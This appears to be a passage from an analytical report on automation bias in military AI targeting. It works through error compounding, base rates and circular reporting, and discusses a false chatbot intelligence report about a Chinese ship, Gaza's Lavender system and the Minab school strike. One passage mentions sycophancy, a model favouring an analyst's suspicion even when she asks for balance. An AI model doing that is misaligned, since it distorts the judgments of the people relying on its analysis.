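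Frequent errors can also keep participants alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding from Lyell and Coiera's review that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. The effect may have been modest in the aircraft task, because participants received no feedback after practice and could discover the error rate only by relying on their own judgment of what they saw. The cadets were better able than the public to notice the error rate because they were good at the task.

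The sessions were also short. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and each Australian trainee watched about four minutes of footage. Sessions this short cannot reproduce months of habit or the tiredness of a twelve-hour night shift. Fatigue might make an analyst more dependent on the software or worse at all tasks, with or without it, and an experiment would need a tired group working without AI to distinguish the two effects.

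None of the four projects measured omission errors. The aircraft task could not test whether people miss something important when the software fails to flag it, because the software either gave an identification or, in the control rounds, gave none and allowed no second answer. Kahn and colleagues name this as a limitation. A suitable test would give analysts a wide satellite image with six launchers, five of them boxed by the software, and compare how often they find the sixth with how often analysts searching without boxes find it.

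The experiments also lacked real consequences. The cadets received their credit however badly they performed, and no one would face an inquiry over a simulated strike. Imagined stakes had some influence, since the Israeli participants became more cautious about the software when a hypothetical strike would cause more collateral damage. The experiments cannot show whether actual responsibility would make officers more cautious or lead them to use the system's recommendation to deflect blame.

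The advice in these experiments was a short identification, a label or a targeting recommendation, never an intelligence report written by a language model. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) quotes Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who worries that such models remove signs of who wrote a text and so deprive readers of context for judging it. He also expects their orderly, step-by-step style to discourage experienced analysts from following the hunches that help them spot rare exceptions. To test these predictions, researchers could give working analysts a summary of forty intercepts that includes one sentence the originals don't support and omits one important intercept. They could then record who opens the originals, who notices each fault, and how analysts perform when they have only the intercepts.

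## How an early error grows as it passes through the analysis

The experiments tested how one person responds to one piece of advice. In a headquarters, one analyst's answer goes into a report, a second analyst cites the report, and a commander may act on it without knowing how the answer was produced. In *When a Guess Becomes a Target*, Daitzman describes targeting as a chain in which people gather intelligence, summarise it, rank risks and review the likely harm to civilians before someone authorises force. He argues that if software distorts an early step, the final decision may be unsound even though a person makes it.

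A doubtful claim can become a firm one as it passes between analysts, even if none of them is careless. Suppose an analyst is 80 per cent sure that a vehicle is a launcher. A colleague treats that as certain and is 80 per cent sure that the launcher belongs to a particular brigade. A third analyst treats both points as certain and is 80 per cent sure that the launcher is still in the forest. A commander who reads only the last figure will think she has an 80 per cent chance of finding that brigade's launcher there. The real figure is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.

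### Searching for something rare

Software can classify almost everyone correctly and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. In a hypothetical example, an armed force searches the records of 100,000 people for members of an armed group. 1,000 of them are members, so the base rate (the share of true cases in the population) is 1 per cent. The software flags 90 per cent of the members (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95 per cent of the non-members unflagged (its specificity).

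The software flags 900 of the 1,000 members. It also flags 5 per cent of the 99,000 other people, which is 4,950. Only 900 of its 5,850 flags are correct, so its positive predictive value is about 15 per cent. An analyst who accepts every flag will wrongly record 4,950 people as members of the group.

A supplier could truthfully describe this software as 95 per cent accurate, because it classifies 94,950 of the 100,000 people correctly. (Software that never flagged anyone would be 99 per cent accurate.) An officer who hears "95 per cent accurate" may assume that 95 per cent of the flags are right. A test could seem to confirm this if the developers used equal numbers of members and non-members, because the share of correct flags depends heavily on how common members are:

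| Members among 100,000 people | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |

When a force starts with a short list of people it has good reason to suspect and then extends the search to a whole city, it moves down the rows of this table. The software's flags become less reliable even though the software has not changed, and analysts who learned to trust them on the short list may not notice.

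Raising the software's specificity to 99.9 per cent would reduce the false flags in the original example to 99, and 90 per cent of its flags would then be correct. But to show that it performs this well, the developers would need to test it on thousands of people they know are not members, and membership is hard to verify.

Although only about 15 per cent of the people on the list are members, the software is still useful for choosing whom to investigate, because it has reduced 100,000 people to 5,850 and kept nine-tenths of the members. The harm comes when the next person in the chain treats the list as the result of an investigation. At an hour for each person, checking all 5,850 would take more than 700 eight-hour shifts, so staff at a busy headquarters will be tempted to skip it.

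### Reviewers who rely on each other

Armed forces count on later reviewers to catch what an analyst misses. In another invented example, three reviewers examine each file in turn, and each would catch 80 per cent of the errors if she worked alone. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, of errors get past all three, which is eight in every 1,000.

If each reviewer trusts the software or the colleague before her and approves three files in four without checking them, she can catch errors only in the remaining quarter. She catches 80 per cent of those, which is 20 per cent of all the errors she receives, so 80 per cent of the total pass through. After three such reviewers, 51 per cent of the errors remain (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), although all three have signed every file.

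This calculation assumes that the reviewers skip different files. If they all skip the same ones, perhaps on the same busy night, about 75 per cent of the errors remain.

Diligent reviewers can also miss the same errors. Suppose all three check every file, but one error in five cannot be detected from the file alone, for example because the satellite image has lost its date. Each reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors, and all three miss the same 20 per cent. A fourth reviewer with the same file would miss them too.

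| How the three reviewers work | Errors that survive, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| They check every file and miss different errors | 8 |
| They check every file but miss the same errors | 200 |
| Each skips three files in four, independently of the others | 512 |
| All skip the same three files in four | 752 |

The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how safe a process is. The first of three reviewers may check less carefully because two others will see the file, and the last because two others have already approved it. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's study, two-person crews missed as many events as people working alone, which suggests that this can happen even when colleagues sit side by side.

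Reviewers may also skip checks because they lack time, as Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, warned in IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Others may get used to agreeing. GZERO Media (2026) cites the journalist Katrina Manson's account of a US Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first. He came round to it and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why it had flagged them. This is one man's experience, and his approvals may all have been correct. But a reviewer who cannot see why the software flagged a target adds almost no protection, and counting his approvals as a separate check would overstate the evidence for each target.

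### One source that looks like several

Circular reporting occurs when several reports seem to confirm each other but come from one source. An informant might tell an army unit that a launcher has moved into a forest. The unit files a report, and an allied agency repeats the claim in its own report without mentioning the informant. An AI summary of the day's intelligence then repeats it. An analyst who searches for the launcher finds three documents that agree, all based on the same informant.

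The effect on her judgement can be large. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the launcher is there, and the informant's report is four times as likely if the launcher is there as if it isn't. (These numbers are invented too.) A 10 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 9. The report multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31 per cent.

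If she treats the three documents as independent, she multiplies the odds by four three times. The odds become 64 to 9, which is a probability of 64/73, or 88 per cent. But the second and third documents repeat the first, so they should not change her belief, and she should still think that the launcher is probably not there.

Long before AI, analysts had to guard against mistaking repetition of one report for independent confirmation. Language models may make the repetition harder to spot. An odd phrase or misspelling that appears in two reports is a sign that they may have a common origin, and a model that rewrites both removes that sign. A model can also turn one report into a summary, a briefing and a database entry within seconds, and each can look like further support.

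Reports can share an error even if nobody copied anything. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an opinion article on the use of AI in presidential decisions, whose author expects the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the military services to rely on the same underlying models, built from overlapping data. If one of those models tends to mistranslate a technical term, analysts at four agencies could independently ask about the same intercept and get the same wrong answer. Their agreement would look like four separate judgements. It would be stronger evidence if each agency also had its own source, such as an informant the others had never met.

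### Asking only for support

An analyst can build a strong case for a false claim from records that are all true. Andrew Moore, a former director of Google Cloud AI, reportedly described how this can happen. He became the first AI adviser at US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, according to *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore* (2023).

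In Moore's hypothetical case, as the Iranian outlet Young Journalists Club reports it, someone in the military becomes suspicious of a house in a civilian area. He thinks a black pickup truck parked nearby may be connected to military activity. He asks an AI system to find evidence for this idea instead of testing it. Within seconds he could have 15,000 apparent confirmations, and the house could still be the wrong target.

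Moore's exact words are uncertain because the outlet's account is second-hand and the article accuses the US military of deliberate crimes, but the reasoning does not depend on who reported it. The system in the example does what the user asked. It finds records that fit his suspicion and leaves out those that don't, without inventing anything. The user shows confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. He also shows automation bias when he lets the long list replace a search for evidence against his suspicion.

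A count of 15,000 matching records means little without a comparison. If a database held 10 million vehicle sightings, phone calls and messages, and 0.15 per cent of them fit the suspicion by coincidence, a search would return 15,000 records for this house and about as many for any other house in the district with a dark pickup outside. Only matches beyond the number expected for an ordinary house count as evidence. Many of the 15,000 might also repeat a single original source, as Young Journalists Club points out.

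Omitted records can do more damage than coincidences. Suppose the starting belief is the same as before, a 10 per cent chance that the house has a military use. One report in the database is four times as likely if the house is military, which raises the probability to 31 per cent. Another record shows the truck making daily deliveries for a bakery, which is ten times as likely if the house is civilian. With both pieces of evidence, the odds are 4 to 90, a probability of about 4 per cent. The user could therefore get either figure from the same database, depending on what they ask for.

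A neutral question does not fully remove the problem. GZERO Media lists sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, among the faults that the US military knows about. If an analyst's earlier messages reveal her suspicion, a sycophantic model may favour it even when she asks for a balanced answer.

### When accepted errors become training data

An error that survives review can influence the next version of the software. In the example of the armed group, suppose that reviewers accept all 900 correct flags and 80 per cent of the 4,950 false ones, because they often defer to the software. The database now lists 4,860 "confirmed" members, 3,960 of them wrongly. If developers train a new model on these records, about four in five of its examples of members will be wrong. The 100 real members the software missed may go into the training data as examples of innocent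 people, which would teach the new model to overlook others like them.

The software would also seem to be performing well. Reviewers accepted 4,860 of its 5,850 flags, so a developer who measures success by acceptance would report a success rate of 83 per cent, although only 15 per cent of the flags were correct. A commander who sees the higher figure might cut review time, which would let more errors into the next round of training.

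Errors can also return without any retraining. If an analyst files a report containing a false claim in a searchable database, a chatbot may retrieve the report the next time someone asks about the subject and present it as a source. Withdrawing the original report is not enough, because summaries and later reports may still contain the claim.

Genuine corrections, such as those the 18th Airborne Corps passed to its developers, have the opposite effect. Developers therefore need to distinguish acceptances that followed a real check from those made without one. Armed forces publish little about how they choose training data, so it is unclear how often they make this distinction.

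### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report passed through several stages of the US military before anyone stopped it, and the military made plans to intercept the ship. CNN broke the story on 18 September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

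The error entered at the analysis step. An analyst at Special Operations Command had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii and asked a chatbot about it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which closely follows CNN's account, the chatbot combined that information with open-source material and secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.

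The analyst's first chance to catch the mistake was to compare the chatbot's answer with the intelligence about the manifest. Either the analyst did not do this, or the comparison did not expose the mistake. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says it remains unclear whether the analyst knew of the misreading before the report circulated.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now studies war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, finds the episode believable. She says in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) that bad intelligence officers have always neglected to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to be confident while seeing less of where it came from.

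The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the format of a standard intelligence report. This added no evidence, but it made the claim look more reliable. According to Ynetnews, military decision-makers are used to treating reports in this format as dependable. Having AI write the report may also have removed a chance to catch the mistake. An analyst who writes a report herself has to decide what to say about her sources and how sure she is, and may discover that she can't support a sentence.

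A second person could have stopped the report before its release. Either no one reviewed it at that stage or the review failed to stop it, and it is not public which. According to Ynetnews, US officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. Different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under inconsistent instructions.

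Once the report circulated, the people who planned the interception and those who prepared to carry it out relied on the same claim. Their preparations might have made the threat seem better established to anyone who saw them, but they were not new evidence about the cargo. The checks depended on one another, and although many people could have objected, few had any separate information on which to base an objection.

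Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, learned that an analyst had used AI to produce it, and found the chatbot's mistake. Keating points out that CNN's account does not explain how they discovered the error. A routine re-examination of the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship would be a dependable safeguard, though a late one, but if officials found the error only because one officer happened to question the report, the next false report might get through.

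When a threat is rare, most of the flags from even an accurate classifier can be wrong. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear weapons components and a chatbot classifies 99 per cent of cargoes correctly. Among 10,000 ships, it would wrongly flag about 100 and probably flag the one real case, so a flag would be right about 1 per cent of the time. If earlier intelligence had raised the chance for a particular ship to one in 100, a flag on that ship would be right about half the time. Neither figure would justify an armed boarding without more evidence.

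### Whether this was automation bias

Keating writes that the episode would seem to be a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible for the analyst, who had some of the underlying intelligence and apparently let a chatbot interpret it. But it is not known how long the analyst had to check the answer or how clear the intelligence about the manifest was. A vague description of industrial equipment might also have misled someone working without a chatbot.

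The term "automation bias" fits the report's readers less well than it fits the analyst. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* says that officials treated the document as regular intelligence and discovered AI's role only when they looked more closely. If so, they were trusting a colleague and a familiar format. A course on the dangers of AI might have helped the analyst, but it would have done little for readers who did not know AI was involved.

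It is also unclear whether a different tool would have prevented the error. Justin Lynch, a defence specialist at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the chatbot was not designed for targeting and "probably shouldn't have been used in the way that it was" (*'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, The Western Journal). But CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, and a former senior official told the network that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

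Keeping general-purpose chatbots out of intelligence work would also be difficult. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, within five months. A ban would have to cover analysts who already use such a tool every day for other tasks.

### What rests on unnamed sources

The public account of the ship incident comes from people whom CNN did not name. US Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to the network's requests for comment. The evidence is stronger for some details than for others:

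| Detail | Basis in CNN's reporting |
|---|---|
| The military moved towards intercepting the ship | Four unnamed sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two unnamed sources |
| The report was "entirely false" | One unnamed source |
| Other AI errors of this kind have occurred | One unnamed source |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not determine it |
| Who stopped the operation, and why they looked again | Not reported |

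Ynetnews attributes the detail about the boarding party to four sources, while Hindustan Times attributes it to two. Even the four may not be independent, since several officials could have heard about the incident from the same colleague or internal review.

The later news coverage shows how easily circular reporting arises. Ynetnews, Hindustan Times, TechRadar and Keating all rely on CNN for the incident, so their articles are not independent confirmation. Some retellings also changed the story. TechRadar's headline puts "nuclear arms" aboard the ship, whereas the intelligence report claimed only components of a weapons programme. The Western Journal attributes the story to the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, although the Pentagon had not commented to CNN. A reader who saw only that version could mistake an anonymous account for an official admission.

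The remark that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. A boarding party would probably have found the real cargo and exposed the mistake. But by then armed Americans would have been on a Chinese ship, and neither government could have been sure how the other would react. A missile strike on the ship would have left much less chance of finding out what it had carried.

### When a chain reduces errors

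A further step in the analysis reduces errors if it brings in evidence that can fail in a different way. If analysts checked the 5,850 people whom the software flagged against a second, independent source with the same sensitivity and specificity, they would confirm 810 of the 900 real members and only about 248 of the 4,950 others. About 77 per cent of the people on the shorter list would be members, up from 15 per cent. But the two steps together would miss 190 members, compared with 100 for the software alone.

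Most of this gain disappears if the second source shares some of the first one's faults. A second program trained on exactly the same data might repeat all the false flags, leaving the list no better than before. Even if it repeated only half of them and assessed the rest independently, about 2,600 false flags would remain. With the same 810 members confirmed, only 24 per cent of the list would be correct. An intercepted call and a satellite photograph usually work well together because they tend to produce errors for different reasons. Two models that interpret the same photograph can both misidentify the same decoy.

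People need to see provenance, the record of where information came from and what was done to it, before they can judge whether two sources are independent. In the launcher case, an analyst who can trace all three documents to one informant will return to the correct figure of 31 per cent. When someone has used AI, the record also has to show what they asked and which documents the model used, because readers can't tell from a polished answer that the question was one-sided. If staff later learn that someone misread a manifest, they can use a good record to find and correct every report that relied on the misreading.

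A single number can hide disagreements that a decision-maker needs to know about. The opinion article that HeadTopics summarises recalls the night in May 2011 when Barack Obama's advisers considered whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. They had largely the same intelligence but gave different assessments. The article describes a hypothetical AI system that combines their views into a probability of 63.7 per cent. The decimal place would make the estimate look precise, but Obama would not have learned which assumptions his advisers disagreed about or which evidence they had dismissed.

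Analysts also need time to act on what they find in the record. Young Journalists Club reports that Moore, in another interview in October 2026, wanted people to be able to examine the chain of evidence and assess independent sources before a final decision. Extra time helps little if reviewers spend it rereading the same file, because they will still miss the 200 errors that leave no trace there.

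How long a commander can wait depends on the target. A launcher may drive away within the hour, but a cargo ship on a long voyage can often be followed while someone checks its manifest. The best time to check is before the report goes out, when one analyst can correct a mistake in a few minutes and no aircraft have taken off.

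## What is known about reliance on AI in the Gaza and Iran strikes

In Gaza from October 2023 and in Iran from February 2026, forces that used AI in their targeting carried out strikes that killed civilians, and critics have blamed people's trust in the software. The evidence from Gaza concerns a practice applied to thousands of targets, with little detail about any one of them. The evidence from Iran is much more detailed, but it concerns a single strike, on a school in the southern town of Minab, and comes largely from anonymous officials.

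### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli military has acknowledged using the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a system that recommends buildings and other structures to attack. It said in a November 2023 statement that the system automatically extracts intelligence and produces a recommendation, which a human researcher compares with their own identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that the military used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the machine produced 100 in a day.

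Lavender, which reportedly marks people instead of buildings, is known mainly through unnamed sources. Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, published by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The officers said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people.

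According to these officers, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war and found about 90 per cent of them correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen a name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, sent an alert when a marked man entered his family home, and the air force often bombed him there.

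The military denied much of this. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system Abraham described is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike.

The two accounts could both be partly true, because a database that cross-references sources could also hold a score for each person. They conflict over what officers did with the result. Testimony from six people with first-hand roles is fairly strong evidence that some units barely checked it, but the six may have served close together, and their experience may not represent the whole army. The military has not published its review records, which could settle much of the question.

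### What the 10 per cent error rate covers

If one name in ten was wrong across the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. The military did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of people killed. The estimate is also uncertain. If the sample had contained 300 names, sampling error alone would put the true rate anywhere from about 7 to 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

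It is also unclear what the staff who checked the sample counted as correct. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have missed some of the most important errors.

The figure also leaves out later mistakes. Lavender might correctly mark a fighter who had left the house by the time the bomb fell. Abraham's sources described strikes that killed a family when the intended target was not there.

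A 20-second review could have corrected very few of the software's errors. Confirming that a target is a man catches an error only when the software has marked a woman, and it cannot distinguish a fighter from a policeman or from another man with the same name. One officer could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts at 20 seconds each, compared with more than 4,600 shifts at an hour each.

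### Hurried operators or a low threshold

Lavender produced a score, so someone had to decide what score made a person a target. One of Abraham's sources said the number of people marked kept changing because it depended on where the army set the threshold, and others described constant pressure from superiors for more targets. One interpretation, which draws on Dwoskin's later Washington Post report *Israel built an 'AI factory' for war* (2024), is that the thresholds commanders chose mattered more than operators' haste.

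A hypothetical example shows how this could be true. Suppose a strict threshold marks 10,000 people, 500 of them wrongly. Commanders then lower the threshold, which adds 27,000 names with weaker evidence, 3,200 of them wrong. The list now has 37,000 names and 3,700 errors. Its error rate has doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, but the number of people wrongly marked has risen more than sevenfold. Even if careful reviewers caught half the errors on the longer list, 1,850 would remain, more than three times as many as the strict threshold produced without any review.

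Abraham's sources said that the army permitted strikes on junior militants even when it expected 15 or 20 civilians to die. The New York Times later reported that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. Under such rules, a strike could kill 20 civilians even if Lavender had identified the target correctly.

Some of the sources' remarks sound like automation bias. One officer said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine's coldness made the work easier. But the officers also describe an army that had told them the list was good enough and did not require them to check the basis for it. On that account, the reliance came mainly from an organisational choice, which also led to the 20-second reviews. The evidence of individual deference would be much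 stronger if reviewers had been given an hour and still spent 20 seconds.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, and calls it the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children.

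The exact death toll is still not known. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted at least 156 dead, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), an advocacy outlet's summary of the mission's report. Iranian state media put the toll at 168, according to an Associated Press story in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. In a speech reproduced in Common Dreams' *'A Threat to the Constitution'* (2026), the Republican congressman Thomas Massie broke the lower figure down into 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents trying to take their children away, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a teacher's unborn child.

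The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and ruled out an errant strike or spillover from the attack on the neighbouring naval base. According to YAC News, the first missile hit the lower floor and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved in the short time between the two strikes.

The building stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the compound and had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. Officials told Bloomberg that the site operated openly as a school, but the main US military intelligence database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

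At least one American analyst had noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that had no connection to the targeting database, so the note did not reach the people who later built the target list. According to Middle East Eye, the New York Times reported that officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

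The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites the New York Times as finding that targeting staff used satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. This does not fit easily with the other evidence, because imagery of that age would date from about 2019, when commercial pictures already showed the walls and the soccer pitch. The image may have been older than reported or too coarse to show such features, which would be faults in the data. Or someone may have mistaken the school for a barracks, which would be a human error of interpretation.

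### What Maven did

In this process, the Maven Smart System came between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews. According to Bloomberg's sources, staff had once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how each served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. If a list of 1,000 targets took ten minutes, that would be 0.6 seconds per target, too little time for anyone to examine each one, so any real scrutiny would have had to come before or after the list was made.

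Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under the wrong classification, along with the other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. The reports do not establish whether Maven's software ranked the school highly or whether people selected it and used Maven to organise their choices. The naval arm of the Revolutionary Guard was already high on Central Command's list, so staff could have chosen a site labelled as one of its facilities without any AI.

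The officials' complaint about AI was more about checking intelligence than selecting targets. They said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear where the staff got this idea. Palantir replied that supplying the data and spotting flaws in the intelligence were not its job, and that nothing showed its software had failed. A person familiar with the matter said that Palantir added a check for such inconsistencies after the strike. If Maven had no comparable check before then, the staff were relying on a feature it did not have.

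This differs from the flight-simulator experiments, in which an aid that normally announced events missed a few. At Minab, the software may have worked as designed. Staff could still have made an omission error, because they seem to have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound.

### Whether Minab was a case of automation bias

Bloomberg's sources described an accumulation of small decisions, not a single catastrophic one. Separating these shows how little of the account depends on deference to software:

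| What reportedly went wrong | Evidence | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The database still listed the school as a military site | Unnamed officials; commercial images show that the site had changed | Outdated data |
| The analyst's 2019 remarks never reached that database | Unnamed officials | Organisational |
| The order for an overwhelming attack left less time to finalise targets | Unnamed officials; the number of targets is public | Organisational |
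| Staff expected Maven to catch stale intelligence | Unnamed officials; Palantir denies that this was its task | Over-reliance on software |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Unnamed officials | Organisational |

The evidence that staff over-relied on Maven comes from officials with direct knowledge of the Pentagon's inquiry, who told Bloomberg that they could share only part of what they knew. Bloomberg also spoke to a larger group of more than two dozen others, who described targeting procedures or gave background. The Free Press Journal doesn't separate the two groups and attributes the whole account to more than two dozen officials "familiar with the matter". The later articles that repeat the evidence add no new source.

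The cruise missile that struck the Iranian school flew to coordinates chosen by staff and did not pick its own target. The errors that officials later described began years before the launch. In March, before officials had described those errors, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

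Without Maven, the wrong entry would still have been in the database. Out-of-date American databases also contributed to NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which did not involve AI. A slower process could have saved the school in Minab only if someone had used the extra time to look at a recent image. Extra time did not prevent a mistake in Kabul in August 2021, when an American drone crew followed a car for hours before a strike that killed ten civilians.

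The cuts to civilian-harm staff had a more direct effect. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's department cut several of these teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team fell from ten to one. Commanders also chose not to involve the team in planning. Its review, which included mapping the civilians around a target, was routine but not mandatory. Bloomberg notes that it is unclear whether such a review would have raised doubts about the school. But someone whose job was to look for civilians would at least have checked the target, instead of staff assuming that Maven had done so.

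Over-reliance on AI is therefore a plausible contributing cause. Outdated data put the school on the target list, and organisational decisions removed several chances to take it off. Staff may have missed another chance because they expected Maven to find the mistake. Calling this automation bias in the strict sense would require evidence that they had time to check the site but did not because of the software.

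### What happened to the investigation

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg's sources, but the government has not publicly accepted this. President Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame. On 14 July he said he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

The military opened a full investigation in March, after a preliminary review had found the United States probably responsible. CNN later reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review connected to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September, officials said the main report had been nearly complete for several months.

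In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, another Bloomberg story, said Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. The elections passed without a published explanation. The cause of the strike was still unnamed on 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian article that draws on The Atlantic.

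### Costs beyond the deaths

A strike on the wrong place also wastes the weapon. The two Tomahawks did nothing to weaken the Revolutionary Guard's navy. In Gaza, according to Abraham's sources, the army used unguided bombs against junior militants to save its more expensive precision weapons. This made each strike cheaper but put more neighbours at risk, and the bomb achieved nothing if the target had already left the house.

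The Minab school strike has also damaged the standing of the American campaign. In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) called the attack unlawful and asked for a war-crime investigation. The News' *UN demands 'justice' after Iran school strike* (2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, spoke of "visceral horror". In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at Minab and at a sports complex in Lamerd, where 22 people died. It said the failure to verify the school "went beyond negligence". The mission's findings are not legally binding, and the State Department did not consider them credible. Central Command denied responsibility for Lamerd.

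Criticism at home came from both parties. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth in October about civilian deaths in Iran. In November Massie, a Republican like Hegseth, introduced eight articles of impeachment against him. One accuses Hegseth of ignoring laws on minimising civilian casualties and cites the Minab strike, according to The Korea Times' *What are the impeachment articles facing Pete Hegseth?* (2026). CBS News' *Why did Hegseth face an impeachment push?* (2026) reports that House Republicans blocked the measure. This anger did not depend on proof that AI was at fault, and the government's silence probably added to it.

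Responsibility is harder to assign because each person involved can point to someone else. Palantir says the government must supply good data. People familiar with its contracts agree, but add that users of such tools often come to expect more than a contract promises. The officers who set the coordinates relied on data from another agency, and the analyst who noticed the changes had recorded them. In Gaza, an officer who approved a name in 20 seconds could say that his superiors had endorsed the list, while they could say that he had approved the target. This problem exists in any large headquarters, but AI adds a supplier and a set of design choices that few of the officers involved can inspect.

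### The evidence for speed and precision

Both armed forces claim that AI makes targeting faster, and the evidence supports them. Kochavi's figures imply that the Gospel produced in half a day what had once taken a year. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and, by the Pentagon's count, 13,000 in the first weeks. But these figures do not show how many of the extra targets affected the outcome of the war. Staff also prepared some targets long before the fighting, as the old entry for Minab shows, so Maven does not explain all of the speed.

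The case that AI makes strikes more precise is much weaker. The Israeli military said in 2023 that the Gospel allowed accurate attacks on Hamas infrastructure with minimal harm to people not involved, but it published no error rates that outsiders could check. "Precision" can mean hitting the point aimed at or hitting a military target. The two missiles at Minab apparently hit where staff aimed them, but whether that point was a military target depended on the intelligence, and better guidance cannot correct wrong intelligence.

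A very low error rate can still mean many mistakes at this volume. If American staff had correctly identified 99.9 per cent of the 13,000 targets, they would have been wrong about 13. Nobody outside the military can say whether the real number was higher or lower. One school was among the first day's 1,000 targets, but an error rate can't be calculated from that case because other mistakes may not have come to light.

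A fair test of precision would compare the rates of mistaken strikes with and without AI, under similar rules and against similar targets. Even with a lower error rate, a force could make more mistaken strikes if it attacked many more targets.

### Records that would show whether reviewers deferred

An investigator would need to know what the software showed a reviewer when they made the decision: the score or ranking, the source of the classification, the date on the image and any warning. The military has to save this information at the time. Palantir has since changed Maven, so running the Minab file through the current version would not show what staff saw in February.

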